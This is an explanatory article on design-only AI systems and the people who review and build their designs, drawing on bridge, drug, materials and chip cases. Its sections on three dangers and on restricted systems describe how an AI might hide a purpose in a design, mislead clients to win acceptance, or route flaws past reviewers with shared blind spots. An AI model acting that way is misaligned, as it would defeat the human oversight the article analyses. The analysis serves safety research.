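# Human implementers between design-only AI and the world

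## Systems that design while people carry out

A design-only system is an artificial intelligence (AI) that produces only designs, plans or answers and takes no action in the world itself. People and organisations pay for the design, license it, order the parts, and build, install and run the result. Whoever does one of these jobs is an implementer. An AI agent, by contrast, carries out steps itself, such as placing orders, filing forms or running machines. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) gives the example of a trip, where a generative system can draft the itinerary, while an agent also makes the bookings and checks that they do not clash with the traveller's other commitments.

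Some research already divides the work this way. Google's Co-Scientist, which helps biologists develop hypotheses, keeps a "scientist in the loop", meaning that researchers regularly use their own judgement to direct it, according to Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026). Several AI safety researchers have proposed that developers deliberately limit far more capable systems to a similar role. Such a system's output would take effect only if people read it and chose to act on it. The proposals differ considerably in what those people would have to do.

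### What the proposals ask of people

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave an early and clear account of such systems in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for assuming that any machine of general, superhuman intelligence would be an agent. His counter-example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver may take it, change the settings or ignore it.

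Karnofsky described tools and agents as two-step programs. Both first calculate which action A would maximise some parameter P, given an existing data set D. An agent then executes A, while a tool summarises the calculation for its user, including A, the intermediate outcomes A would probably cause, and other actions that also score well on P. Karnofsky thought programmers could separate the two steps in nearly all existing software, and so could replace execution with display. People using a tool compare the options and choose among them. They also decide what the system may learn next, because a tool takes D as fixed and can only recommend collecting more data. Karnofsky thought people could stop reviewing particular steps of data collection once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

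Karnofsky conceded that a tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first. He saw no reason to expect deliberate trickery, since neither step instructs the program to choose what it displays in order to maximise anything. His critics disputed this. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had already argued that a system that only answers questions still needs goals, because it must direct a search through an enormous space of possible answers. Karnofsky found that argument vague, since much ordinary software searches without goals. In *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012), Yudkowsky recast the proposal as a kind of "planning Oracle", using the field's word for a question-answering system.

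A commenter in a 2012 discussion thread, *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, raised a more exact difficulty. To score an action, the program must predict an outcome, but the outcome of what? It could predict what happens if people implement the action, or what happens if the computer outputs the action. Under the second reading, people's reactions to the display enter the calculation, and a display that sways them can score higher than one that does not. (Others in the thread thought the question moot, because agents are faster and would displace tools anyway.)

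In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), K. Eric Drexler proposes that very capable AI could consist of many services, each developed for a bounded task, rather than one general agent. Engineering design is one of his worked cases. A conversational front end records what the client wants, and a second layer turns this into technical specifications. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them against the objectives and constraints. Designs that pass screening and compare well with their competitors may go into use, and experience in use informs later designs. People say what they want, choose among options with different costs, benefits and risks, and oversee the result. Drexler regards that oversight as part of the design work, since the purpose of the work is to give people what they want.

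Drexler was aware of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that an oracle could recruit people as unwitting tools. In response, he would score an adviser on V, the worth of its design once built, given that the client accepts it. An adviser optimised for results would instead be scored on p × V, where p is the chance that the client accepts and a rejected design is worth nothing. Suppose that V is 10 and p is 0.5, which gives a score of 5. If understating the maintenance costs raises p to 0.9, the score rises to 9, so the adviser is rewarded for misleading the client. Under Drexler's scoring, understating the costs doesn't raise the score, which is 10 whether or not the client accepts. He warns that developers who compete for users may still end up rewarding appealing advice.

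The argument establishes what a scoring rule rewards, but not whether a trained network has learned to do it. That second question is central to *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020). Under one of the proposals, "STEM AI", developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would then use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a network is computing, to confirm that the model considers nothing outside those subjects. The result is a restricted system, meaning one that its developers deliberately keep from certain knowledge. Here, the missing knowledge is a human model, which is whatever a system has learned that lets it predict how people think, judge or react. A system without one should be far less able to trick the people who read its output.

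Evan Hubinger gives people the job of inspecting the model. He offers protein folding and nanotechnology as examples of problems it could solve, but does not discuss who would turn a solution into a product. A related proposal, "microscope AI", leaves even more to people, who train a model to predict some body of data, use transparency tools to learn what it has picked up, and make the decisions themselves. Hubinger thinks this could be competitive where decisions are few and important, but of little help where they are too numerous and too small to justify paying a person to make them.

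Hubinger acknowledges two weaknesses in STEM AI. He expects that, in the limit, the best-performing model of this kind would have goals at odds with people's, so safety depends on training and inspection keeping the actual model away from that limit. A model that considers only science and engineering could also create another model that considers more. This second weakness matters for a design-only system because a design can contain software. Hubinger's proposal also conflicts with Drexler's, in which design services would use detailed predictions of what people approve and disapprove of to drop bad options early. Hubinger would withhold that knowledge from the model.

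The most developed of these proposals is the "Scientist AI" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to estimate how probable an answer is. Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build it. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances (the means a system has of acting), and aims to limit goal-directedness and affordances while pursuing intelligence.

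Bengio and his co-authors foresee the system helping scientists, blocking dangerous actions by other AI systems, and assisting research on safer AI. In scientific work, it holds a range of competing theories and proposes the experiments most likely to decide between them. People run or simulate the experiments and return the data, and the cycle repeats. Bengio and his co-authors acknowledge that such a system still affects the world through its users' decisions. To limit this, they suggest asking it to answer as though its output had no influence on events, and having a second copy assess what harm releasing the answer might do. They also warn that asking for action plans could bring back some of the dangers of agents. A bridge design is arguably closer to an action plan than to a probability, so the warning matters for most of what a design-only system would produce. Even LawZero does not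 intend the separation between predicting and acting to be permanent. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes agentic extensions of the system as a current direction of LawZero's research.

### A footbridge, step by step

None of these works follows a design through to a finished object, so an invented case may help. A town wants a footbridge over a river. Its project engineer gives an optimiser the span, the weight of a crowd, the clearance above the water, the price of steel and a limit on cost. The optimiser returns several candidates, each with drawings, calculations and a list of parts, and has no further role. The job titles below vary from place to place, but somebody normally holds each of the powers described.

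| Step | What changes hands | Who can say no | A likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The brief, then the candidate designs | The town's project engineer | No candidate suits the site |
| Review | Drawings and calculations | The structural engineer who signs for them | A joint cannot carry its load |
| Financing | A cost estimate and a short summary | The town's finance director, or a bank's lending officer | The town cannot afford the upkeep |
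| Permit | An application with the signed drawings | The permit officer | The deck sits too low for a flood |
| Purchasing | A parts list with specifications | The purchasing manager | No reputable supplier offers a part |
| Fabrication | Workshop drawings | The fabricator's production manager | A welder cannot reach the seam |
| Installation | Finished sections and a lifting plan | The site manager | The sections do not fit, or the lift is unsafe |
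| Operation | The bridge and its maintenance manual | The town's bridge inspector | The deck moves or the steel cracks |

Of the eight people who can stop this bridge, only the structural engineer has the specific job of asking, before anyone cuts steel, whether it will stand up. The finance director sees a price and a one-page summary. The production manager sees joints and seams, and may not know how large a crowd the town expects. Whole-plan visibility, the ability of at least one responsible person to see every part of a plan and what the parts do together, probably rests with the project engineer, who also chose the design and may be reluctant to reconsider it. Refusing also has worse consequences the later it happens. A refusal at review means some redrawing, but one on the riverbank leaves the town with several tonnes of made-to-measure steel, and the inspector's comes when people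 are already walking across the bridge.

The implementers also add institutional knowledge that the optimiser never had. They know how organisations, markets, rules and officials work in practice, and whom to ask for what. The purchasing manager knows which supplier delivers late, the project engineer knows that the permit officer likes to see a sketch before the formal application, and the production manager suggests bolts where the drawing shows a weld. A bridge can therefore be built even if the system that designed it has little of this knowledge.

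### Three dangers

What those eight people need to notice depends on what has gone wrong. In an honest design error, the brief might give the weight of a crowd but omit the sideways push of people walking, so that the lightest deck that satisfies the brief sways. An engineer who works out the loads afresh has a fair chance of finding the omission, because nothing shaped the flaw to get past her usual checks. Karnofsky expected this sort of failure even from a well-behaved tool.

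A different problem arises when the operator, who runs the system and writes the brief, intends harm. The system may design exactly what he asks for. A corrupt official might request a bridge just strong enough to pass inspection and pocket the savings, or someone with worse intentions might request one that will fail under a festival crowd. A reviewer who compares the design with the brief will find that they match. Someone who wonders why anybody would write such a brief is better placed to object. But the operator can use his own knowledge of institutions to choose a lenient reviewer, split an order between suppliers or lie on a form. Drexler lists the empowerment of bad actors among the risks of his own model.

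The third danger is a design that the system has shaped towards an end of its own. Suppose the drawings include a motorised damper to stop the bridge swaying, and the optimiser also wrote the damper's control software, which does something besides damping. Unlike an accidental flaw, one that serves a purpose may be placed where reviewers are least likely to look, particularly if the system can predict what they check. The case for expecting such behaviour is largely theoretical: subgoals such as self-preservation and power are useful for almost any goal. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) adds that evidence of deceptive behaviour in existing AI systems has been mounting. That evidence comes mostly from tests of language models, so it is only indirect evidence that a system would tamper with a bridge design.

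Their paper offers a formal argument against this third danger. To do serious harm, a predictor would have to underestimate that harm in a coordinated way across many queries. Such coordinated patterns are rare among the predictors that training might produce, and the proposed training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers. On the paper's stated assumptions, training is therefore unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor. Bengio and colleagues explicitly exclude harm from honest mistakes and from misuse by people. Even if the argument holds in full, the town still needs a structural engineer to catch the swaying deck and someone suspicious enough to catch the corrupt official.

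How much safety the arrangement provides therefore depends on three things. The first is whether the chain of implementers catches honest errors, malicious requests and designs with a hidden purpose, or whether people only assume that so many signatures amount to an independent audit. The second is whether a plan can exploit what the implementers know about people and institutions, even if the system that designed it was kept ignorant of both. The third is whether the chain survives competition once a rival can have an AI agent file the application and order the steel the same afternoon.

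## How AI-designed drugs, materials and chips reach use

Drug companies, chemists and chip makers already take designs from computers and decide which ones to test, make and sell. Their experience gives some idea of which problems a chain of implementers catches in practice. In drug development, the decisive evidence comes from patients. In materials science, it comes from chemists who try to make the compound, and in chip design, largely from tests that engineers run before manufacture.

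### Rentosertib, from a ranked list to patients

Rentosertib is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that progressively scars the lungs. Patients survive an average of three to four years after diagnosis, according to *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025), an announcement from Peking Union Medical College Hospital in Beijing. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, used AI to choose the protein the drug would act on and then to design the molecule.

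Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024) describe both steps in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. A program called PandaOmics combined data from patients' tissue with maps of how proteins interact and text from publications, clinical trials and grant applications, then returned a ranked list of genes. The researchers had set filters to favour little-studied kinases (enzymes that switch other proteins on or off) that a small molecule could reach. The top result was a kinase called TNIK, which nobody had yet studied as a target for treating this disease.

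The researchers then chose a pocket on TNIK where a drug might bind, and a second program, Chemistry42, generated molecules to fit it. The researchers picked candidates that looked new and possible to make, and had them synthesised and tested. The early leads bound strongly to TNIK, but they dissolved poorly, broke down quickly in liver preparations, and interfered with enzymes that the body uses to process drugs. Further work produced rentosertib, which reduced scarring in mice and rats. Getting from target to candidate took about 18 months. The designers used laboratory results to decide what to change, as well as to accept or reject finished designs.

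In phase 1, the first stage of human testing, researchers check a drug's safety and measure how the body absorbs and clears it. Insilico's main phase 1 trial had 78 healthy participants. Xu Zuojun of Peking Union then led a phase 2a trial, an early and fairly small test in people with the disease. His team enrolled 71 patients at 22 centres in China for 12 weeks. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the team randomly assigned them in equal proportions to a placebo or one of three regimens: 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, or 60 mg once a day. Patients could continue their usual medicines, and neither they nor the doctors treating them knew who had received the placebo.

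The main lung measurement in the rentosertib trial was forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can breathe out after a full breath in. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml at the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml on placebo. Buntz (2025) wrote in *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results* that this might be the first peer-reviewed phase 2a result for a drug whose target and structure both came from generative AI.

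The result is promising but shaky. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the highest dose and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. A rough calculation from these figures puts the difference between the groups at 119 ml, give or take about 130 ml, so chance could still explain it. The hospital's announcement also reports better quality-of-life scores in the high-dose group, but AJMC notes that the investigators called the quality-of-life data "largely inconclusive". PUMCH reports no serious safety problems. The most common side effects were diarrhoea and abnormal liver function, and both cleared up once patients stopped taking the drug.

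A blinded trial can show whether patients on an AI-designed drug breathe better than patients on placebo, without anyone needing to understand how the program chose the molecule or trust the company that ran the program. The rentosertib trial was not fully independent of the drug's designers, however. Feng Ren, the first author of the paper on the drug's discovery, is also the second author of the trial report.

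The next trial is larger and longer, and aims to enrol 320 patients for 52 weeks of treatment, according to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). It will run at 47 centres in China and measure how fast patients lose lung capacity over a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026. In the same statement, Xu said that final approval would come three to four years after the start of phase 3, and only if things go well. That is at least twice as long as the company took to get from a drug target to a molecule.

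### Zasocitinib and the regulators

Another drug, zasocitinib, is further along. It is a daily pill for plaque psoriasis, which causes inflamed, scaly skin. BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* describes it as designed with AI. The drug blocks TYK2, an enzyme involved in inflammation. Unlike TNIK, TYK2 was an established target, and Bristol Myers Squibb already had a drug that acts on it, Sotyktu.

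The Japanese company Takeda bought zasocitinib from Nimbus Therapeutics for $4 billion upfront in 2022, according to Fierce Biotech's *Takeda's zasocitinib proves 'top-notch' for difficult-to-treat psoriasis in phase 3 update*. The purchase was also a review of the design, because Takeda, which has its own scientists, had to decide whether the evidence so far justified paying for the drug and then for large trials.

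Takeda's two main phase 3 trials enrolled 693 and 1,108 patients across 21 countries and compared zasocitinib with a placebo and apremilast, an existing psoriasis pill. After 16 weeks, 71% of patients on zasocitinib in the first trial had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32% on apremilast and 11% on placebo. In the second trial, the figures were 69%, 30% and 13%. In a separate trial against Sotyktu, an older drug, more than 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin at 16 weeks, more than two and a half times the rate on Sotyktu.

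Takeda has since announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted its application for zasocitinib under priority review, a faster track, with a decision expected in the first quarter of 2027. The European Medicines Agency has also begun a review. Acceptance means only that the FDA will examine the application. Zasocitinib had no approval anywhere at the time.

### How many drug candidates survive

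*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* by Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) is the usual starting point for success rates. *Redefining drug discovery* reports that 24 AI-discovered molecules had completed phase 1 by the end of 2023, and 21 of them (88%) had succeeded. The historical success rate is 40–65%. In phase 2, the rate for AI-discovered molecules was about 40%, similar to that of other drugs, and was based on even fewer molecules.

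If both rates held, about 35 in every 100 molecules that entered phase 1 would get through phase 2, compared with 16 to 26 at the historical rates. But the sample is so small that three more phase 1 failures would have lowered that phase's success rate to 75%.

*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* offers an explanation for the gap between phase 1 and phase 2 results. Success in phase 1 depends mainly on whether the molecule is tolerable and behaves predictably in the body, while success in phase 2 also depends on whether acting on the chosen target helps patients. AI may have become good at designing tolerable, predictable molecules without becoming much better at picking targets. Andreas Bender and colleagues, as *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* summarises, give AI less credit for the phase 1 result. They argue that most AI-derived programmes work on familiar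 biology and chemistry, where safety problems are less likely. A fair comparison would then be with conventional drugs aimed at equally familiar targets, rather than with the historical average.

Newer counts include more drugs but do not provide updated success rates. IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026), a survey by a consultancy, cites a 2026 conference abstract that counted 117 AI-enabled treatments from 63 companies. Sixty had completed phase 1 and eight had completed phase 2. A completed trial may have failed, and many of the other trials were still in progress. The term "AI-enabled" also covers both drugs such as rentosertib, for which AI proposed the target and the molecule, and drugs for which software only sped up an ordinary search.

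| Stage | Who decides whether to continue | What share gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | The company's scientists and managers | Companies rarely publish this |
| Phase 1 | The company, with regulators' permission for human trials | 21 of 24 by the end of 2023 |
| Phase 2 | The company and its investors | About 40%, from very few molecules |
| Phase 3 | The company, which decides whether to file | Too few results for a rate |
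| Approval | The regulator | No approvals by July 2026, according to trackers that IntuitionLabs cites |

The failures show that different trial stages test for different problems. Schrödinger, a company that designs drugs computationally, stopped a cancer drug in phase 1 after the treatment caused two deaths. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment met its safety goal in a trial of 91 adults but failed to relieve itching and inflammation. In other cases, outsiders often cannot tell whether a company dropped a drug because it does not work, because the evidence is too weak to justify another trial, or because the money would earn more elsewhere. For example, Recursion, another AI drug company, abandoned REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain. *AI in Drug Discovery* points to limited efficacy, although half of the high-dose patients in an earlier readout had smaller lesions,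 compared with 28% on placebo.

### Hundreds of thousands of predicted crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant et al., 2023) describes Google DeepMind's GNoME, which uses neural networks to estimate a crystal's energy from its structure. The researchers checked promising candidates with standard quantum-mechanical calculations and used the results to train the networks further. They counted a crystal as stable if it could not lower its energy by breaking down into other known compounds. GNoME produced 2.2 million structures that were stable when compared with previously known crystals. About 381,000 of them remained stable when the researchers also compared the new structures with one another.

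Other scientists had already made 736 of GNoME's 381,000 stable structures, or about 0.2%. This percentage is not comparable to the survival rates for drugs, because nobody had tried to make most of the remaining structures and the chemists who made the 736 were not working from GNoME's list. The matches are evidence that the predictions can be right, but they provide little evidence about what happens when a laboratory picks a prediction and tries to make the material.

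Turning a predicted crystal into a usable material takes work that the prediction leaves out. A chemist has to find starting ingredients, temperatures and heating times that yield the intended crystal rather than another that forms more easily. Some laboratories now give part of this work to robots. Someone must then measure whether the crystal has the properties the application requires, and a manufacturer must establish that it can produce the material cheaply and consistently. DeepMind identified 528 of the predicted structures as possible lithium-ion conductors, which might be useful in batteries but still had to be tested.

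In *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?* (2024), the materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined Google DeepMind's claims and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many of the proposed compounds closely resembled known ones, and some contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They also objected to calling the predictions "materials", a word they would reserve for compounds with some demonstrated use. DeepMind told 404 Media that it stood by its paper's claims, and noted that scientists had already made hundreds of the predicted crystals. This is better evidence that the predictions are credible than that they are useful.

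Most proposed crystals stay in a database until somebody finds a reason to spend a few weeks on one, so no regulator or review board has to reject them. This keeps bad predictions out of products very effectively, but it is poor evidence of how well chemists would detect a bad prediction, because they never look at most of the list.

### Chip layouts and the tests before manufacture

To design a chip, engineers first turn a specification into a description of the circuit in a specialised programming language. Software converts this description into a network of logic gates, the small switching circuits that do the computing. Engineers then use more software to decide where the components sit on the chip and how the wires run. A factory called a foundry makes the chip from the finished layout. Google has used AI at two points in this process.

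*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaChip, an AI system that designs chip layouts. The system places large components, such as blocks of memory, one at a time on an empty chip. Conventional software then fills in the much smaller cells, and the system receives a score based on estimates of wire length and crowding. Over many attempts, it learns which early placements lead to good scores. Google has used AlphaChip's layouts in several generations of its Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), the chips on which it trains and runs AI models.

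Researchers dispute whether AlphaChip beats the alternatives. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method as closely as they could and compared it with a commercial tool and with simulated annealing, a much older technique that makes random changes and gradually becomes stricter about which ones it keeps. Both alternatives generally did better. Google's researchers replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) that the comparison left out pre-training, in which the system practises on other chips first, and used far less computing power. The critics wanted results on public designs that anyone could reproduce.

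Google's use of AlphaChip's layouts shows that they can meet the requirements for manufacture, but not that they are better than what a commercial tool would have produced.

AlphaEvolve is a system in which language models propose changes to computer code and automatic tests score them. In *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov and colleagues report that it worked on the description of an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU and found unnecessary bits in the circuit. Google's chip designers confirmed that the smaller circuit still gave correct results, so the existing design process could check the proposal thoroughly. That process could also have made this saving without AlphaEvolve, since the paper adds that software used later in the process found it independently.

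Before sending a layout to the foundry, engineers carry out sign-off, a set of tests that every design must pass, no matter who or what produced it. The list below gives the main tests and the functional verification that comes before them.

| Test | What engineers check | A fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Functional verification | Whether the circuit behaves as specified, using simulation and mathematical proof | A wrong answer for certain inputs |
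| Equivalence checking | Whether the gates do the same thing as the circuit description | Logic that changed in translation |
| Static timing analysis | Whether signals arrive within each tick of the chip's clock | A path that is too slow |
| Power analysis | Voltage and current across the chip's supply wires | A region that receives too little power |
| Design-rule checking | Whether the shapes obey the foundry's manufacturing rules | Two wires too close together |
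| Layout-versus-schematic checking | Whether the drawn connections match the intended circuit | A missing connection |

These tests are exacting, but they miss some problems. In a 2024 industry survey by Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14% of chip projects needed no second manufacturing run. Engineers found the remaining problems in the first finished chips. So even where tests are unusually precise and designers want them to work, a good deal of checking happens only after the chip is made.

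### Designs that set out to mislead

In all three fields, the people in the chain were looking for ordinary failure. They had good methods for checking whether a drug helps, a crystal forms or a chip runs at the right speed. Nobody in these cases is known to have submitted a design meant to pass the tests and do harm later, so we cannot estimate from the success rates how often they would stop one.

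The tests put some limits on deception. A drug with no benefit is unlikely to appear effective in a blinded trial, however persuasive the program that designed it. Rare or delayed harm is much harder to detect. Suppose that half of the 320 patients in rentosertib's phase 3 trial take the drug, and that a drug of this kind seriously harms one patient in a thousand. There is about an 85% chance that none of those 160 patients is harmed this way. Harm that begins two years after treatment would not appear in a 52-week trial. Drug regulators therefore continue to collect reports of side effects after approval, but by then many more people have taken the drug.

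The weak point in checking a chip is the circuit description that engineers use as their reference. If someone adds a hidden function while drawing the layout, comparing the layout with this description should expose it. If the function is in the description itself, the layout will match, the timing may be perfect and the foundry will be able to make the chip. Simulation might also miss the function. If it activates only on one particular 64-bit number, there are about 18 billion billion possible triggers, and trying them all at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years. An engineer who reads the description and asks what that part of the circuit is for has a better chance of finding the function, if she can understand what she reads.

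## What the AI must know when people supply the institutional knowledge

The programs behind rentosertib only had to propose a target and a molecule, because people found the trial centres, obtained the permissions and enrolled the patients. A restricted system such as Hubinger's STEM AI would rely on people in the same way. If those people supply the institutional knowledge the system lacks, withholding that knowledge from it may do little to limit the effects of its designs.

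### Specified, open and unmentioned steps

A plan for the footbridge involves three kinds of step. The optimiser specifies some in full, such as the thickness of a steel plate. For others, it gives only the goal, such as "obtain approval". It never mentions the rest, which the town's staff add from experience.

| Part of the project | Specified | Open | Unmentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | The position of the foundations | Obtain access to both banks | The farmer on the far bank wants the crane gone before lambing |
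| Money | The quantity of steel and its likely price | Secure funding | The council sets its budget only in February |
| Permission | The height of the deck above the water | Obtain approval | Anglers blocked the last scheme and will expect a visit |
| Purchasing | The size and grade of each part | Find a qualified supplier | The cheapest supplier is close to bankruptcy |
| Assembly | The order in which the sections go up | Hire a crane | The short road to the site has a weak culvert |

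If the developers removed all information about organisations and officials from the optimiser, the specified steps would hardly change, because the way steel bends doesn't depend on who pays for it. Some open steps would become vaguer, and others would drop out of the plan. Neither change would delay the town for long, because the project engineer has applied for permits before and would apply for this one even if the plan left out approval.

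Engineering knowledge and institutional knowledge are hard to separate, though. Design rules for bridges record what earlier committees and inspectors thought acceptable, and an optimiser that knew none of them would probably draw bridges that no official could approve. The town can avoid this by stating the limits in the brief as numbers, without explaining who enforces them. Specifying one step can also settle another that was left open. If the drawings call for a grade of steel that only one mill produces, the optimiser has in effect chosen the supplier, even if it has no information about suppliers.

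### Why the restriction may do little

An organisation, such as a town, that wants a bridge and knows how to build one can complete almost any workable design. The town's finance director already knows how to raise a loan, so the optimiser does not need to supply that knowledge. The project depends on the combined knowledge of the town and the optimiser, and the town has the part that the developers withheld from the optimiser.

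Much of this completion is routine. A purchasing department will order a motorised damper because it is on the parts list, whether or not anyone there knows what a damper does. It would order a dangerous component just as efficiently. Withholding knowledge of purchase orders from the optimiser therefore does nothing to stop its designs from being built on the riverbank.

The argument applies only to plans that an organisation wants to complete and can. Nobody has tried to make most of GNoME's predicted crystals, for instance. The argument also doesn't account for a town choosing suppliers, dates and reviewers to suit its own purposes. Those choices may not be the ones that a hidden purpose in the design would require.

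### What a restricted system cannot choose

Without institutional knowledge, a system cannot pick a careless supplier, time an application for the week when the strict official is on holiday, or fit a plan to the habits of the official covering for them. These choices can make a large difference. Suppose a flaw in the bridge has to get past a structural engineer, a permit officer and the fabricator's inspector. Five people could do each job, and one of the five would miss the flaw. If the jobs are assigned at random, the flaw passes all three checks with probability 1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5, or 0.8%. If the plan steers each job to the person who would miss the flaw, the flaw is nearly certain to pass.

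The figures are invented, but they show that an AI system's ignorance of institutions protects people only where reviewers differ. If all five structural engineers, all five permit officers and all five inspectors would miss the flaw, it passes every time, even if the system knows nothing about them. A flaw that several reviewers miss for the same reason is a shared blind spot. Repetition can also let a flaw through without the system knowing the reviewers. If 100 towns build from designs with a flaw that only some reviewers would miss, and nobody who catches it warns the others, there is about a 55% chance that at least one flawed bridge gets through.

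The restriction may also be hard to maintain. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), the AI safety researchers Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue for more work on systems that have no human model. A good psychological model of people, they point out, would help a system to work out which mistakes its overseers might make and which loopholes they might overlook. But they concede that even neutral-looking tasks contain some information about the people who set them. Their example is a city's transit system, which is difficult to specify without describing passengers. A footbridge brief similarly reveals that the users come in crowds and that somebody is short of money. If the town also returns rejected designs with reasons, the optimiser may learn what the permit officer accepts, although nobody ever told it that permit officers exist. (Designs shaped to win approval in this way raise problems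 of their own.)

### Who devises the strategy

Kumar and Garrabrant also question how useful such a system would be. Somebody has to turn a vague aim into a task that makes no reference to people, and a system without a model of humans cannot do much of that work. They ask how anyone would use a system that had mastered, say, atomically precise manufacturing to bring about a better future.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took this objection further. He considered the hope that whoever first builds a very capable system could use it to protect the world from more dangerous ones. Any plan for doing so depends on how governments, rivals and the public would respond, which a system without a human model cannot take into account. People would have to devise the strategy themselves and use the system only for particular powerful technologies. Shah thought this would be very difficult, though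 he admitted he was relying on little more than intuition. He still favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering, which require less modelling of people than sales or marketing.

Shah's objection is about usefulness, but it also has a consequence for safety. Before the optimiser can start, the town council must decide that it wants a footbridge at that spot rather than a ferry or a bus. Other people can ask the councillors why they decided that, and can vote them out. But if the decision is bad, a better bridge design won't improve it.

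Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, describes how the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks and OpenAI looked for a cheaper way to make a protein. OpenAI's language model GPT-5 designed the details of more than 36,000 experiments, and an automated laboratory ran them. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people chose the problem, the goal and the limits within which the model worked. The team reduced the cost to $422 per gram, compared with an earlier record of $698. The biggest improvement came when the team gave GPT-5 internet access and analysis tools, but they improved two of the biological materials at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the model.

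### What skilled hands add

Implementers contribute tacit skill as well as contacts and strategy. Tacit skill is know-how that people acquire through practice and cannot fully put into words. Nobody could have written down some of the steps that a plan leaves out, because the person who performs them does not notice doing so.

*Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, describes a Soviet plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan that received samples and extensive written protocols for a weapon designed at a Russian institute. The plant's staff could not produce the weapon until scientists from the institute came to work beside them. Even then, it took five years in all, partly because the staff had to adapt the protocol to local equipment and conditions, and the result differed from the original. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that tacit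 knowledge belongs to teams and organisations as well as to individuals, so no single person has all of it. On her account, even a complete and correct design may be of little use to an implementer without the right colleagues.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from AI could make up for missing skill. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use large language models (LLMs) and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks, the participants worked independently on tasks that together model how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. The prespecified main outcome was completion of the three central tasks. Four people in the LLM group (5.2%) and five in the internet-only group (6.6%) completed all three.

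This doesn't establish that the LLMs were useless. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the organisation that ran the trial, explains that few participants succeeded because they had to complete all three tasks, so one or two lucky people could change the result. Two more successes in the LLM group would have put it ahead. Hong and colleagues therefore ran an unplanned analysis that pooled the results of all the tasks. They estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. On the assumptions of that analysis, there is a 95% chance that the true factor lies between 0.74 and 2.62, a range that includes both a moderate hindrance and a substantial benefit.

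Even so, the result was lower than experts and experienced forecasters had expected. They had predicted that 27% of the LLM group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks. AI had looked much more helpful in tests without laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet alone.

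A natural explanation is that the novices had good instructions and clumsy hands. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found that this was only part of the story. With colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, they reread the participants' conversations with the LLMs and their laboratory notebooks. In one of the central tasks, the original analysis counted 56 people in the LLM group who had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. The notebooks showed that just 29 had gone on to use the right materials and a suitable method. Among people with a workable plan, the success rate was therefore about 41%, rather than 21%. (Those who went wrong earlier might have done worse at the bench, so 41% is best read as an upper estimate.)

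The LLMs often gave incorrect advice, and many of the faults were in steps that the AI had specified and the novices did not correct. Hong and colleagues suggest that beginners may know too little to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. An experienced biologist is more likely to do both.

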